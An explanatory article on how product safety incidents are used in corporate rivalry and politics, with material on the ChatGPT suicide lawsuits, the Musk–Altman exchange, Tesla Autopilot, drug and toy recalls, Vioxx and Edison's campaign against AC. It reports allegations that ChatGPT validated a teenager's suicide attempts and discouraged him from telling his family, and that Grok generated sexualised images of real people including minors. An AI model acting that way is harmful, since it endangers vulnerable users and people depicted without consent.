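# How safety incidents are used in corporate rivalry and political power struggles

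## What a safety incident is and who has a use for one

A safety incident is an event in which a product or system causes harm or escapes the limits set for it. Engineers and regulators study these events to prevent the next one. A competitor can also use an incident to win customers, a legislator can base a bill on it, and an executive's opponents can try to turn it into a change of leadership. Drug and social media companies have both had incidents used against them in these ways, and in 2026 this was a regular part of the rivalry among frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Because incidents can be used against them, all companies have a reason to hesitate before publishing bad news about their own products.

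### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary depends on whether harm has happened yet. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) was written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Harm here means injury (including mental harm), disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. "Safety incident" is a somewhat wider term than "AI incident" because it applies to any product and also covers a system that got past its limits without hurting anyone.

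One example of a safety incident is a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Tesla at highway speed struck the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, described the crash in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which set out its findings on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software.

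A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards rather than incidents. In one near miss, attackers hid malicious code in a fake update to software that plans military drone missions, and defenders caught it in time. The OECD's online monitor of AI incidents lists this as an incident, on the ground that harm was imminent, so the distinction is unclear even within the OECD, which created it.

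A hazard finding is evidence from testing that a product could cause serious harm, before any harm has happened. For example, a company's testers might type suicidal messages into an unreleased chatbot and find that it never suggests a crisis line. The company makes a voluntary disclosure if it publishes that result without being legally required to, while an employee who gives the result to a reporter against the company's wishes is leaking it.

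Companies can use voluntary disclosures to argue their case. After a Tesla driver died in a crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, Tesla wrote on its blog that Autopilot had been on and the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. Federal crash investigators objected to the release and removed Tesla as a party to their investigation.

### Who wants what

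Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Several parties had a use for the incident. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicide attempts and at times discouraged him from telling his family, according to *Incident 1192* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. They sued, and plaintiffs generally want damages and often a change to the product. OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) records that OpenAI offered condolences and announced plans for stronger safety measures. A company in that position wants credit for candour, or at least for fixing the problem.

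The OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Raine's mother was campaigning for a law to protect minors from chatbots, and legislators were considering bills. Campaigners want the rule itself. A death with a named victim helps legislators, who want both to pass a bill and to have voters remember who wrote it.

A safety incident gives governments leverage over AI companies. Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, after prosecutors read ChatGPT conversations involving the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A company under criminal investigation has a strong reason to change its product before any legislature acts.

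Factions inside a company want control of it. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that former OpenAI directors testified that they removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023 over concerns about his honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight. A faction trying to remove a chief executive could readily use an incident that the executive had kept from the board. Competitors want the company's customers and staff, and they know the type of product well enough to explain what went wrong.

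### From event to demand

There are four steps between an incident and its use. Someone learns of it, someone gets the blame, someone presents it as evidence of something more general, and someone attaches a demand. The attempt to use the incident can fail at any step.

Incidents can be hard to learn about. Tesla receives crash data over the mobile network, so it can miss a crash if the car has no signal or its antenna is damaged. It mostly learns only of crashes that set off airbags or seat-belt tensioners, and airbags go off in 18% of police-reported crashes in the US. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that this system had never reported to Tesla. With chatbots, the evidence is in private conversations. PolitiFact could quote Adam Raine's because his family supplied transcripts. Sometimes the company holds facts that outsiders learn only later. After the February 2026 attack on a school in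 Tumbler Ridge, press reports summarised by the AI Incident Database indicated that OpenAI had not alerted police beforehand because the case did not meet its internal threshold for an imminent risk.

Blame can be misplaced when the cause of an incident is unclear, or when there are two causes and the accuser names only one. When the Raines sued over their son's suicide, OpenAI denied responsibility. It argued that he had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had repeatedly encouraged him to seek help, according to OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025). Carmakers can similarly blame inattentive drivers. In Tesla's case, the US auto safety regulator, NHTSA, faulted both the drivers and the company. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of Autopilot played an apparent role, but called that misuse foreseeable because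 Tesla's controls and warnings were too weak to keep drivers watching the road.

The next claim is that the case shows something general, but one crash proves only that such a crash can happen. To go further, NHTSA analysed 109 crashes with usable timing data and found that in 59 of them an attentive driver would have seen the hazard coming for at least five seconds. In 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of the drivers braked in the last second or not at all. The agency also compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and found Tesla an outlier, with a weak check on drivers' attention and permissive software. Most people who generalise from an incident don't do this much work.

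The demand can fail because nobody with power takes it up. It can also go beyond what the case supports, or be for something that would not have prevented the harm. In Tesla's case, the demand matched the finding, and the company recalled every car with Autopilot in December 2023 to strengthen the controls. NHTSA still opened a new inquiry the following April into whether the remedy worked.

### Motive and truth

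Nearly everyone in this process wants something, but an accuser's interest is not a reason to dismiss the accusation. Whether Autopilot kept drivers attentive depends on the cars and the drivers, not on who raises the question. A rival chief executive can make a correct accusation for bad reasons, and grieving parents can be wrong about the cause even though few people would fault their motives.

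Motive predicts which facts people select. Someone who sells a competing product has strong reason to look for the other company's accidents and cite the largest figure available, and little reason to look for accidents at their own company. So an accuser's visible interest is a reason to check the claim and ask what they left out.

Most of that checking consists of asking whether the incident is established, whether it is relevant to the demand, whether the comparison is fair, and whether the accuser applies the same standard to himself.

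### Nine deaths against fifty

On 20 January 2026 Elon Musk wrote "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT" on his social network X, sharing a post that alleged nine deaths linked to ChatGPT since its release in 2022, five of them suicides. Musk runs Tesla and xAI, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT. He co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman in 2015, left its board in 2018, and was suing it at the time of the post, with a trial due that spring. Altman replied within hours, NDTV (2026) reported. He called the cases tragic and complicated, said that almost a billion people use ChatGPT, some of them in fragile mental states, and wrote of Tesla that "apparently more than 50 people have died from crashes related to Autopilot." A week earlier, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide* (2026), OpenAI had accused Musk of a campaign of harassment meant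 to help his own AI company.

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026) helps check how well established the ChatGPT deaths were. It reviewed press coverage up to the day before the exchange and found 71 articles about psychiatric harm linked to chatbots, but only 36 separate cases. Of the 61 articles with data on their main source, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots and one on police or medical documents. The articles usually called the causal link "alleged". Musk's figure of nine deaths was therefore a count of allegations. Some or all of them may be correct, but a post on X could not show that.

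Altman's number, like Musk's, counts deaths that people have linked to a product, and the number it caused could be quite different. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. Twenty-nine were fatal. The agency excluded seven of these because Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash, four because another vehicle was at fault, and four because it could not tell. In 13 of the remaining 14, the Tesla ran into something in its path, and those 13 crashes killed 14 people. NDTV's article mentions a report of nearly 1,000 crashes and over two dozen deaths, which looks like the same table before the exclusions. Tallies that run to late 2025 do pass 50, so Altman was not necessarily wrong.

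Nine deaths among vulnerable people are a decent argument for better crisis safeguards, especially for minors, but a poor one for Musk's demand that everyone stop using ChatGPT. Altman replied by pointing to deaths in Teslas, which may well support a demand for changes to Autopilot but have no bearing on whether ChatGPT is safe.

The comparison is where the exchange really falls apart. To rank the two products, one would need something like this for each:

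risk per hour of use = deaths the product caused ÷ (number of users × hours per user)

Neither man knew the numerator of that fraction, and the only part of the denominator either gave was Altman's user count for his own product. The missing numbers can change the answer enormously. Suppose, for illustration, that five million drivers have used Autopilot. Fifty deaths would be one per 100,000 drivers, while nine deaths among a billion ChatGPT users would be one per 110 million, so Autopilot would look over a thousand times as deadly. Counting hours of use instead of users would change that ratio by an amount nobody in the argument knew.

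Accounting for cause could change the comparison even more. Worldwide, roughly 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, so one would expect about 90,000 suicides a year among a billion users even without a chatbot. If ChatGPT caused one more death for every hundred of those, it would add 900 deaths a year, but a list of nine wouldn't reveal that. The list could look exactly the same if ChatGPT prevented one in a hundred. Cause is easier to establish in crashes, because investigators can often tell from a car's data log whether the software was steering. Even so, NHTSA declined to rely on report counts alone to compare Tesla with other carmakers that have similar systems.

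Both men judged the other's product by a standard they didn't apply to their own. Musk has defended Autopilot by arguing that it improves safety overall, but he didn't consider ChatGPT's overall benefit. Altman set the deaths linked to ChatGPT against its billion users, then cited deaths linked to Autopilot without saying how many people used it. Altman also complained that Musk had previously attacked ChatGPT for being too restrictive. Grok had just been through a scandal over images it made of real people, including minors, in bikinis. Musk presented himself as a champion of AI safety on the witness stand that April, and Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that Grok's record of sexual images had not come up in that week's testimony. In November, two Democratic attorneys general sued several of his companies over such images, according to Scripps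 News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

### How an accusation became an incident

Musk had already made the comparison under oath, in a deposition for the OpenAI lawsuit recorded in September 2025 and unsealed early the next year. He testified that "nobody has committed suicide because of Grok" but that apparently people had because of ChatGPT, as The Hans India's *Musk Accuses OpenAI of Safety Lapses, Says Grok Has ‘Cleaner Track Record’* reported. The claim about Grok is very hard to establish. A lack of lawsuits is weak evidence that there were no deaths, and a chatbot with fewer users would produce fewer cases even if it were equally risky.

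The OECD's monitor then logged the remark as a separate AI incident, titled *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of Causing User Harm Amid Legal Disputes* (2026). The entry lists the harm as "Physical (death)" and psychological, although the event it describes was a man's testimony and involved no death. The AI-written justification treats lawsuits and investigations as confirmation that the harms had occurred, which the lawsuits are meant to determine.

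The mistake follows from how the monitor works. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service groups articles into events, and OpenAI's language models sort those events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. Another model checks whether a new event matches an older entry. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate event, and the OECD does not verify the news reports.

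Lawsuits and political campaigns last much longer than four days. The OECD monitor has at least three entries for Adam Raine's death, from August 2025, when his parents sued, November, when OpenAI denied responsibility, and April 2026, when his mother was campaigning. The AI Incident Database, whose editors merge reports of the same event, lists his death under one number. That database had reached number 1,618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), while the OECD monitor showed about 19,438 incidents and hazards in late November. Duplicates explain only part of the gap, since the monitor also counts hazards and scans the news automatically.

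Incident counts still depend on news coverage, even after careful merging. TIME reported that the AI Incident Database's count grew 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and attributed part of the rise to increased media attention. In the monitor's data, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Quarrels over an incident also generate coverage, so a rival who brings up old deaths can raise the count without anyone new being harmed. Someone who wants to show that AI is getting more dangerous can then cite the higher total.

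## What one company's accident does to its competitors

Any accident can both help and hurt a company's competitors. They make a competitive gain when customers, staff or influence move to them from the company that had the accident. They suffer spillover when customers, investors or regulators start to distrust the whole industry, and they lose sales, share value or reputation although they had no part in the accident. For example, when Elon Musk told people to keep their families away from ChatGPT, xAI stood to win customers only if the people he frightened moved to Grok. If they gave up on chatbots, xAI would lose customers too.

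Both effects often occur together, and a competitor's net gain or loss is the difference between them. Suppose an accident drives a million customers away from one company, and 700,000 of them switch to its competitors while the rest stop buying the product. The competitors gain 500,000 customers overall if the accident also scares away 200,000 of their existing customers, but lose 200,000 overall if it scares away 900,000.

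Which effect is larger depends partly on how alike the products seem, since people who can't tell two products apart tend to avoid both. It also depends on the cause, because customers have good reason to worry about other manufacturers if they all use the same dangerous ingredient, but little reason if the problem was a bad batch from one dirty factory. The prospect of new rules matters too, because rules can cost every company money even if no customer changes brand.

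### Measuring the effect with share prices

Sales figures are often secret or slow to appear, while share prices are public and change within minutes of news. Economists therefore often use an event study, which compares a share's return around the time of an accident with the return it would probably have had without the accident.

The researcher first takes a stretch of ordinary trading days before the event and estimates how the company's shares usually move with the market. This gives two numbers: β, which is how far the shares tend to move when the market moves by 1%, and α, which is their average return on a day when the market stays flat. The abnormal return (AR) on a given day is the actual return (R) minus the return that these numbers predict:

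AR = R − (α + β × market return)

The researcher then adds up the abnormal returns for the days around the event. The sum is an estimate of what the news did to the company's value. Suppose a drug company withdraws a product on a Monday, and a competitor's shares have an α of 0.05% and a β of 1.2:

| Day | Market return | Competitor's predicted return | Competitor's actual return | Abnormal return |
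|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −1.0% | −1.15% | −0.50% | +0.65% |
| Tuesday | +0.5% | +0.65% | +1.00% | +0.35% |
| Wednesday | 0.0% | +0.05% | −0.15% | −0.20% |

The competitor's shares fell on Monday, but by less than expected on a day when the market fell 1%. Over three days, its abnormal returns add up to +0.80%, or $400 million for a company worth $50 billion.

This result alone would be weak evidence. If the shares' abnormal return typically varies by 1.5 percentage points a day for no identifiable reason, it will vary by about 2.6 points over three days (1.5 × √3), more than three times the measured gain. Averaging over 50 unrelated withdrawals would cut this noise to under 0.4 points, so researchers pool as many events as they can find.

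Even with pooled events, share prices respond only to surprises, so a recall that investors expected can be expensive without moving the share price. An abnormal return of zero for a competitor could mean that nothing happened, or that a large gain and a large spillover loss cancelled out. The method also measures investors' expectations, which may be wrong, and doesn't explain them.

A competitor's shares may fall on the day of a recall because of other news. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009) encountered this problem in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, their study of the American toy recalls of 2007. Shares in the toy maker RC2 dropped on the day in August when its competitor Mattel recalled almost a million toys, but RC2 had also announced disappointing earnings that day. Of the 25 recalls in their share-price sample, 23 had another recall within the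 surrounding 21 days, so they could not separate what a company lost through its own recall from what it lost through someone else's.

### Do investors punish the whole industry?

The best-known evidence for spillover comes from Jarrell and Peltzman's *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), which covers drug recalls from 1974 to 1982 and car recalls from 1967 to 1981. In 32 drug recalls, the company responsible lost an average of 6.1% of its value over ten trading days, about twelve times the direct cost of the recall. Jarrell and Peltzman estimated that cost mostly from the wholesale value of the spoiled goods.

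An index of about fifty other drug companies lost an average of 1.2% over the same days, although Jarrell and Peltzman had guessed that competitors would benefit. This is small for any one company, but if all the companies had been the same size, the others together would have lost over nine times as much as the one with the recall. The industry's loss also had little to do with how serious the recall was. Jarrell and Peltzman found this hard to explain, since product failures seemed to happen at random and one company's bad batch was no reason to expect another's.

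Jarrell and Peltzman attributed the gap between the responsible company's share losses and its direct costs to lost goodwill: investors seemed to expect customers to buy less of the company's other products too. Lawsuits did not seem large enough to explain the gap, even for the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to the deaths of some users. Its withdrawal in 1974 cost its maker, A. H. Robins, about $150 million in share value, and Jarrell and Peltzman estimated the full cost of the withdrawal, including lawsuits, at less than a third of that. But the lawsuits cost far more than either they or investors had expected. Robins went bankrupt in August 1985, two months after their paper appeared, and a court later had it set aside nearly $2.5 billion for the women it had injured.

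The car results are weaker. Jarrell and Peltzman reported losses for car makers and their competitors, but Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, a re-examination under the same main title, found no statistically significant fall in share prices after the car recalls. Cars are a harder case because their recalls were so frequent. The sample had 116 recalls by three companies in fifteen years, or nearly eight a year. Ten-day windows around them would cover up to 77 of the roughly 250 trading days in a year, so one maker's recall could easily fall in the window of another's. Jarrell and Peltzman also warned that car recalls were too frequent to be much of a surprise.

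Dranove and Olsen (1994), in *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements*, proposed that one company's dangerous drug lowered its competitors' share prices because investors worried about the cost of stricter American testing rules. They looked at drugs that companies recalled just before Congress tightened US drug law in 1962. Shares fell across the industry after announcements of dangerous side effects. Sales of other drugs didn't fall, which suggests that patients and doctors had not come to distrust drugs in general. European drug makers that did little business in the US avoided the fall in share prices, as the explanation predicts.

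Dranove and Olsen also found that in the 1970s and 1980s, only the makers of recalled drugs lost share value. That contradicts the 1.2% loss Jarrell and Peltzman found among competitors for largely the same years. Their figure is small and they could not explain it, so the evidence for spillover is stronger for 1962, when investors had a specific new cost to fear. *The Effect of FDA Advisories on Branded Pharmaceutical Firms' Valuations*, by Conti, Huskamp and Berndt, also suggests little spillover from more recent warnings by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. Reason's *When the FDA Freaks Out About a Drug* quotes its findings that shares in the company concerned fell 3% in three days and 11% in five, with no changes among substitute drugs that the warning did not cover.

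### What customers do

Sales data show customers' reactions more directly, and toys are a good case because the products vary so much. American toy makers and retailers recalled large numbers of toys in 2007, mostly because of lead in toys from China, where nearly the whole industry manufactured. In the published version of their study, Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012) count 212 recalls of toys and other children's products that year and report large losses for manufacturers that had recalled nothing. In the working paper, those manufacturers' Christmas sales of infant and preschool toys were about 25% lower than in earlier years. A weak economy probably doesn't explain the drop, since book sales were flat and video game sales rose by about 43%.

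The shared practice of manufacturing in China therefore produced a large spillover. Within the industry, though, the effect on competitors depended on how closely their toys resembled the recalled ones. RC2 had recalled 1.5 million wooden trains and accessories from the Thomas the Tank Engine range in June. By Freedman and colleagues' adjusted figures, its Christmas sales of Thomas vehicles fell by 58.5%, and other companies' sales of Thomas vehicles fell by 42.9%. Sales of toys with no connection to RC2, Thomas or vehicles fell by 21%. Thomas trains from different companies look much alike, and many parents probably could not remember which company had made the recalled ones.

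By contrast, after Mattel recalled figures from the Dora the Explorer range, its sales of Dora figures and playsets fell by 53%, but competitors' sales of other Dora products rose by more than 40%. Buyers were unlikely to confuse these products, which included umbrellas and a toy kitchen, with small painted figures. Children still wanted Dora, so parents bought them other Dora products. These are single cases, without enough data for statistical tests, but competitors with the same licence had opposite results depending on what they sold.

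Customers can also turn away from competitors that resemble the company in ways unrelated to the cause of the incident, such as nationality. In September 2015 the US government revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the scandal lowered the value US buyers placed on other German makers' vehicles by an average of $2,057 and cut these makers' annual US sales by 34.6%. The estimates come from a model of how buyers choose cars and a difference-in-differences comparison, which sets the change in one group's sales against the change in a group that the scandal should not have affected.

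That percentage compares actual sales with what the companies would have sold without the scandal, so it depends heavily on the model used to estimate those sales. Bachmann and colleagues estimated a smaller loss in an earlier version: BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart together lost sales of about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. They attributed the loss mainly to damaged reputation and partly to a general move away from diesel, and found that buyers who left Volkswagen for another German make offset some of it. Buyers also had some reason to distrust other German diesels, because Mercedes-Benz's parent company, Daimler, agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it had cheated on emissions too.

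Studies of drug withdrawals have found both harms and benefits to competing drugs. *The Competitive Effects of Drug Withdrawals* reports that after the makers of two diet drugs withdrew them in 1997 because of potentially fatal side effects, more patients gave up on the remaining diet drugs, but total use of those drugs still rose. Another pill was the obvious substitute for patients who still wanted to lose weight. In *Spillover effects of prescription drug withdrawals*, Cawley and Rizzo (2008) then compared withdrawals in six classes of drugs between 1997 and 2001. The results varied by class, with stronger evidence that withdrawals hurt competing drugs than that they helped them.

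### Vioxx and its competitors

The case of the painkiller Vioxx shows how a company can gain from a competitor's safety problem and then, within a few months, be harmed by it. Merck launched Vioxx in 1999 for arthritis and other pain. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen reduce pain and inflammation by blocking the enzyme COX-2, but they also block a related enzyme, COX-1, and this can damage the stomach lining. Vioxx belonged to a new class, the COX-2 inhibitors, designed to block only COX-2. Its main competitor was Pfizer's Celebrex, a drug of the same class. Pfizer also sold a newer COX-2 inhibitor, Bextra.

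Merck tested whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen in a trial called VIGOR, which gave about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis one drug or the other. Patients on Vioxx had fewer serious stomach and bowel problems (2.1 per 100 patients per year, against 4.5 on naproxen) but more heart attacks. The article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, written partly by Merck employees, gave the heart attack rates as 0.4% on Vioxx and 0.1% on naproxen, and suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen was protective or Vioxx was dangerous.

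The article left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group, which would have raised the count from 17 to 20, against 4 on naproxen. In December 2005 the journal's editors published an expression of concern. They wrote that at least two of the authors had known of the three cases months before publication, and that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript shortly before submission. The authors replied that the three heart attacks had happened after a cut-off date set in advance. That was true, but the cut-off for stomach problems was a month later, which favoured Vioxx. Merck had reported the missing cases to the FDA, but doctors who relied on the journal did not know about them.

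A second trial, APPROVe, settled the question about naproxen because it compared Vioxx with a placebo, which could not protect anyone's heart. The trial tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel from returning. Among about 2,600 patients, 46 on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other event caused by a blood clot, against 26 on placebo. Merck announced on 30 September 2004 that it was withdrawing the drug. Angell (2012) writes that an estimated 20 million people had taken Vioxx by then, that it had annual sales of $2.5 billion, and that Merck's shares fell by more than a quarter that day. The fall reduced Merck's market value by about $27 billion, nearly eleven times the drug's annual sales.

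Pfizer now had a chance to take over Merck's patients. Millions of people who had found Vioxx effective needed another drug, and Pfizer's Celebrex was the most similar one available. Pfizer quickly said that its own trials showed no increase in heart risk. But Celebrex's similarity to Vioxx also raised the suspicion that it carried the same danger. Within a week the *New England Journal of Medicine* had put two critical editorials on its website. *The focus now shifts to COX-2 inhibitor class* reported that in one of them, the physician Garret FitzGerald argued that after the APPROVe trial, anyone who believed the danger was peculiar to Vioxx had to prove it.

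Pfizer could not do so for long. In October it warned doctors about heart problems in patients who had taken Bextra after bypass surgery. The results of a trial of Celebrex for preventing bowel growths, similar to Merck's trial, came out on 17 December, and Pfizer's shares fell 11% that day. In the version published later, 1.0% of patients on placebo had died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure, against 2.3% of those on 400 milligrams of Celebrex a day and 3.4% on 800. The numbers were small (7, 16 and 23 people), but the risk rose with the dose, and the result fitted what had happened with Vioxx.

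In April 2005 Pfizer withdrew Bextra at the FDA's request because of the heart risk and rare but severe skin reactions. Celebrex stayed on sale with the FDA's most prominent type of warning. The agency also called for heart-risk warnings on older prescription painkillers such as ibuprofen, so the spillover reached beyond the COX-2 class. Although Celebrex was the closest substitute for Vioxx, which was no longer on sale, its sales fell by about half, from $3.3 billion in 2004 to $1.7 billion in 2005.

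It took more than ten years to find out how much of this Celebrex deserved. PRECISION, a trial funded by Pfizer and published in November 2016, compared Celebrex with ibuprofen and naproxen in about 24,000 arthritis patients with raised heart risk. Death from cardiovascular causes, heart attack or stroke occurred in 2.3% of patients on Celebrex, 2.5% on naproxen and 2.7% on ibuprofen, so Celebrex was no worse for the heart than the older drugs. But the average dose was about 209 milligrams a day, well below the doses that had looked dangerous in 2004. More than two-thirds of the patients stopped taking their assigned drug before the end, and the trial had no placebo group. PRECISION supports Celebrex at ordinary doses as an alternative to ibuprofen, but it does not show that Celebrex is harmless.

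The distrust of 2004 was therefore justified for Bextra and for high doses of Celebrex, but probably excessive for Celebrex at the doses most patients took. Pfizer could not quickly prove this, because a trial large enough to settle the matter took a decade.

### Why AI companies might share safety research

AI companies publish a good deal of safety research but tend to keep their methods for making models more capable to themselves. One explanation is that a company can gain customers when a competitor's model lacks a capability, but can lose them when that model causes an accident. If ChatGPT can't do a customer's task, Anthropic can show its own chatbot, Claude, doing it, and the customer switches. If ChatGPT deletes the customer's files, however, Anthropic will struggle to show that Claude never would, and the customer may avoid AI altogether. Sharing a safety technique therefore protects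 a company's own sales, while sharing a capability technique lets competitors copy it and take customers.

The statistics support part of this argument. To show with 95% confidence that a model deletes files less than once in 100,000 tasks, a company needs about 300,000 representative tasks with no deletions. Few customers could check such a claim. Pfizer had the same difficulty with Celebrex, even though the harm in that case was much more common than one in 100,000.

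The argument also implies that companies will spend too little on safety. If an accident would cost the industry $10 billion, but the company responsible would bear only $4 billion of that, the company has a financial reason to count only the $4 billion when deciding how much to spend on prevention. Freedman and colleagues reached the same conclusion about toy makers and suggested that common safety standards would benefit the industry.

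But the spillover argument fits rare and serious failures best, especially those of AI agents that act with little supervision. Many other safety failures are easy to compare between companies. Anyone can type the same suicidal messages into two chatbots and publish the replies. Customers also notice quickly when a model refuses harmless requests, and better safety research can reduce such refusals. A company that does better in these areas can win customers from its competitors, much as it would with a better capability, so it has a reason to keep its methods secret.

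In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models. If such tests become good enough for customers to rely on, a company with a safe model can prove it, and a competitor's accident will hurt it less. That would be good for customers, but it would also give companies less selfish reason to share safety research.

Companies do share this research, but that is only weak evidence that they fear spillover. Researchers like to publish, publications help with recruitment, and a company may want regulators to think well of it. If fear of spillover were the main reason, companies would probably be most eager to share methods for preventing the rare, serious failures that could discredit everyone, and to make sure that their least careful competitors adopted them.

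There is much less evidence on how customers react to AI incidents than to drug or toy incidents. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that misuse and malfunctions "can erode trust and impede adoption", but it also says that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week and that adoption has been faster than the personal computer's. OpenAI gave about the same figure for ChatGPT alone in August 2025, the month Adam Raine's parents sued the company over their son's death. The following January, Altman put the number at almost a billion. New users therefore more than replaced any who gave up chatbots, or left ChatGPT for a competitor, because of the lawsuit and the coverage that followed.

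That does not rule out either effect. A fast-growing product can lose many customers it would otherwise have had and still grow, which is why Bachmann and colleagues needed a comparison group for German cars. An event study would not have helped much, because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when the Raines sued, and the share prices of its large competitors, such as Google, depend on many things besides chatbots.

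Driverless taxis provide a clearer case. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had withheld video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept its permits and by autumn 2024 was giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week. The damage could have spread to Waymo, since the two services looked much alike to passengers, but a regulator had examined the accident and blamed only Cruise, in part for conduct unrelated to driverless technology.

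Chatbot makers cannot count on that. A legislature that responds to one company's accident will usually regulate the whole industry. The other companies then have to pay for compliance, as drug companies did after the 1962 law, even if they keep every customer. This may give AI companies a stronger reason than lost sales to care about one another's accidents.

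## How companies use a competitor's accident

A competitor's accident can win a company customers or frighten them away from the whole industry, and the company can try to influence which happens. To gain, it has to persuade people that the danger is specific to the competitor. Some companies have made that case openly, and others have paid someone else to make it. Drug makers have raised safety doubts with the regulator, while Anthropic has advertised its own trustworthiness. Several AI companies have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor is careless.

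### Edison against alternating current

In the 1880s electric light competed with gas, so deaths from electric shocks could have hurt every company that sold it. The inventor Thomas Edison tried to direct the fear at one kind of electricity. His companies sold direct current (DC), which flows one way, at about 110 volts. George Westinghouse's company sold alternating current (AC), which reverses direction many times a second, and sent it through the streets at about 1,000 volts. The high voltage saved money because a wire wastes power in proportion to the square of the current:

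power lost = current² × resistance of the wire

At ten times the voltage, a wire can deliver the same power with a tenth of the current, losing only a hundredth as much power along the way. Transformers could then lower AC to a safer voltage near the customer's building. DC had no practical equivalent of the transformer, so Edison's stations could serve only customers within about a mile.

Poorly insulated high-voltage wires hung over New York's streets, and several people had died after touching them. In February 1888 Edison's company published a pamphlet that described deaths from competitors' high-voltage systems. That June an engineer named Harold Brown wrote to the *New York Evening Post* about a boy who had died after touching a broken wire. Brown called for a legal limit of 300 volts on AC, which would have removed most of AC's advantage.

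Brown then prepared demonstrations at Edison's laboratory. At Columbia College in July, he gave a dog DC shocks of up to 1,000 volts, which it survived, and then killed it with AC at 330 volts. In December he killed two calves and a horse with AC at the laboratory, in front of members of a committee advising New York State on its new electric chair. The state chose AC, and Brown obtained used Westinghouse generators for the executions. One of Edison's lawyers suggested "to westinghouse" as a verb for the punishment.

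Brown was right that AC is more dangerous than DC at the same voltage, because it disturbs the heart's rhythm more easily. But transformers lowered the AC voltage before it entered customers' homes, so customers were not choosing between the two at the same voltage. Many of the dangerous street wires supplied arc lamps, which ran on thousands of volts, some of them on DC. So killing a horse could not show which company's system caused more deaths per customer.

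In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in the wires above a busy Manhattan street, and his body hung in front of a crowd. The next month Edison wrote in the *North American Review* that he would like to ban alternating currents, calling them "as unnecessary as they are dangerous." He argued that burying the wires would only move the deaths into manholes and houses. Westinghouse replied in the same magazine that in 1888 streetcars had killed 64 people in New York, gas 23 and electricity five. Like Altman when he compared ChatGPT with Autopilot, Westinghouse did not account for how many people used each. The city cut down dangerous overhead wires that winter and forced companies to put their wires underground.

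Edison's campaign did not stop AC. In August 1889 the *New York Sun* published letters stolen from Brown's office. They showed that Brown, an apparently independent engineer, had been working with Edison's company and another of Westinghouse's competitors. In February 1890 Edison testified in Virginia for a bill to limit voltages, but legislators rejected it. In 1892 financiers formed General Electric by merging Edison's company with one that sold AC, and Edison lost control. Westinghouse lit the Chicago World's Fair in 1893 and won the contract for the first big generators at Niagara Falls.

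The campaign also took time that Edison's company could have spent developing AC. It failed mainly because others could fix the defect he was attacking. Better insulation and buried wires made high voltage much safer, and AC was still cheaper over long distances.

### Hiding the sponsor

People give more weight to a warning from someone who has nothing to sell. This is why a company might pay an outsider to accuse a competitor, and why Brown's letters embarrassed Edison.

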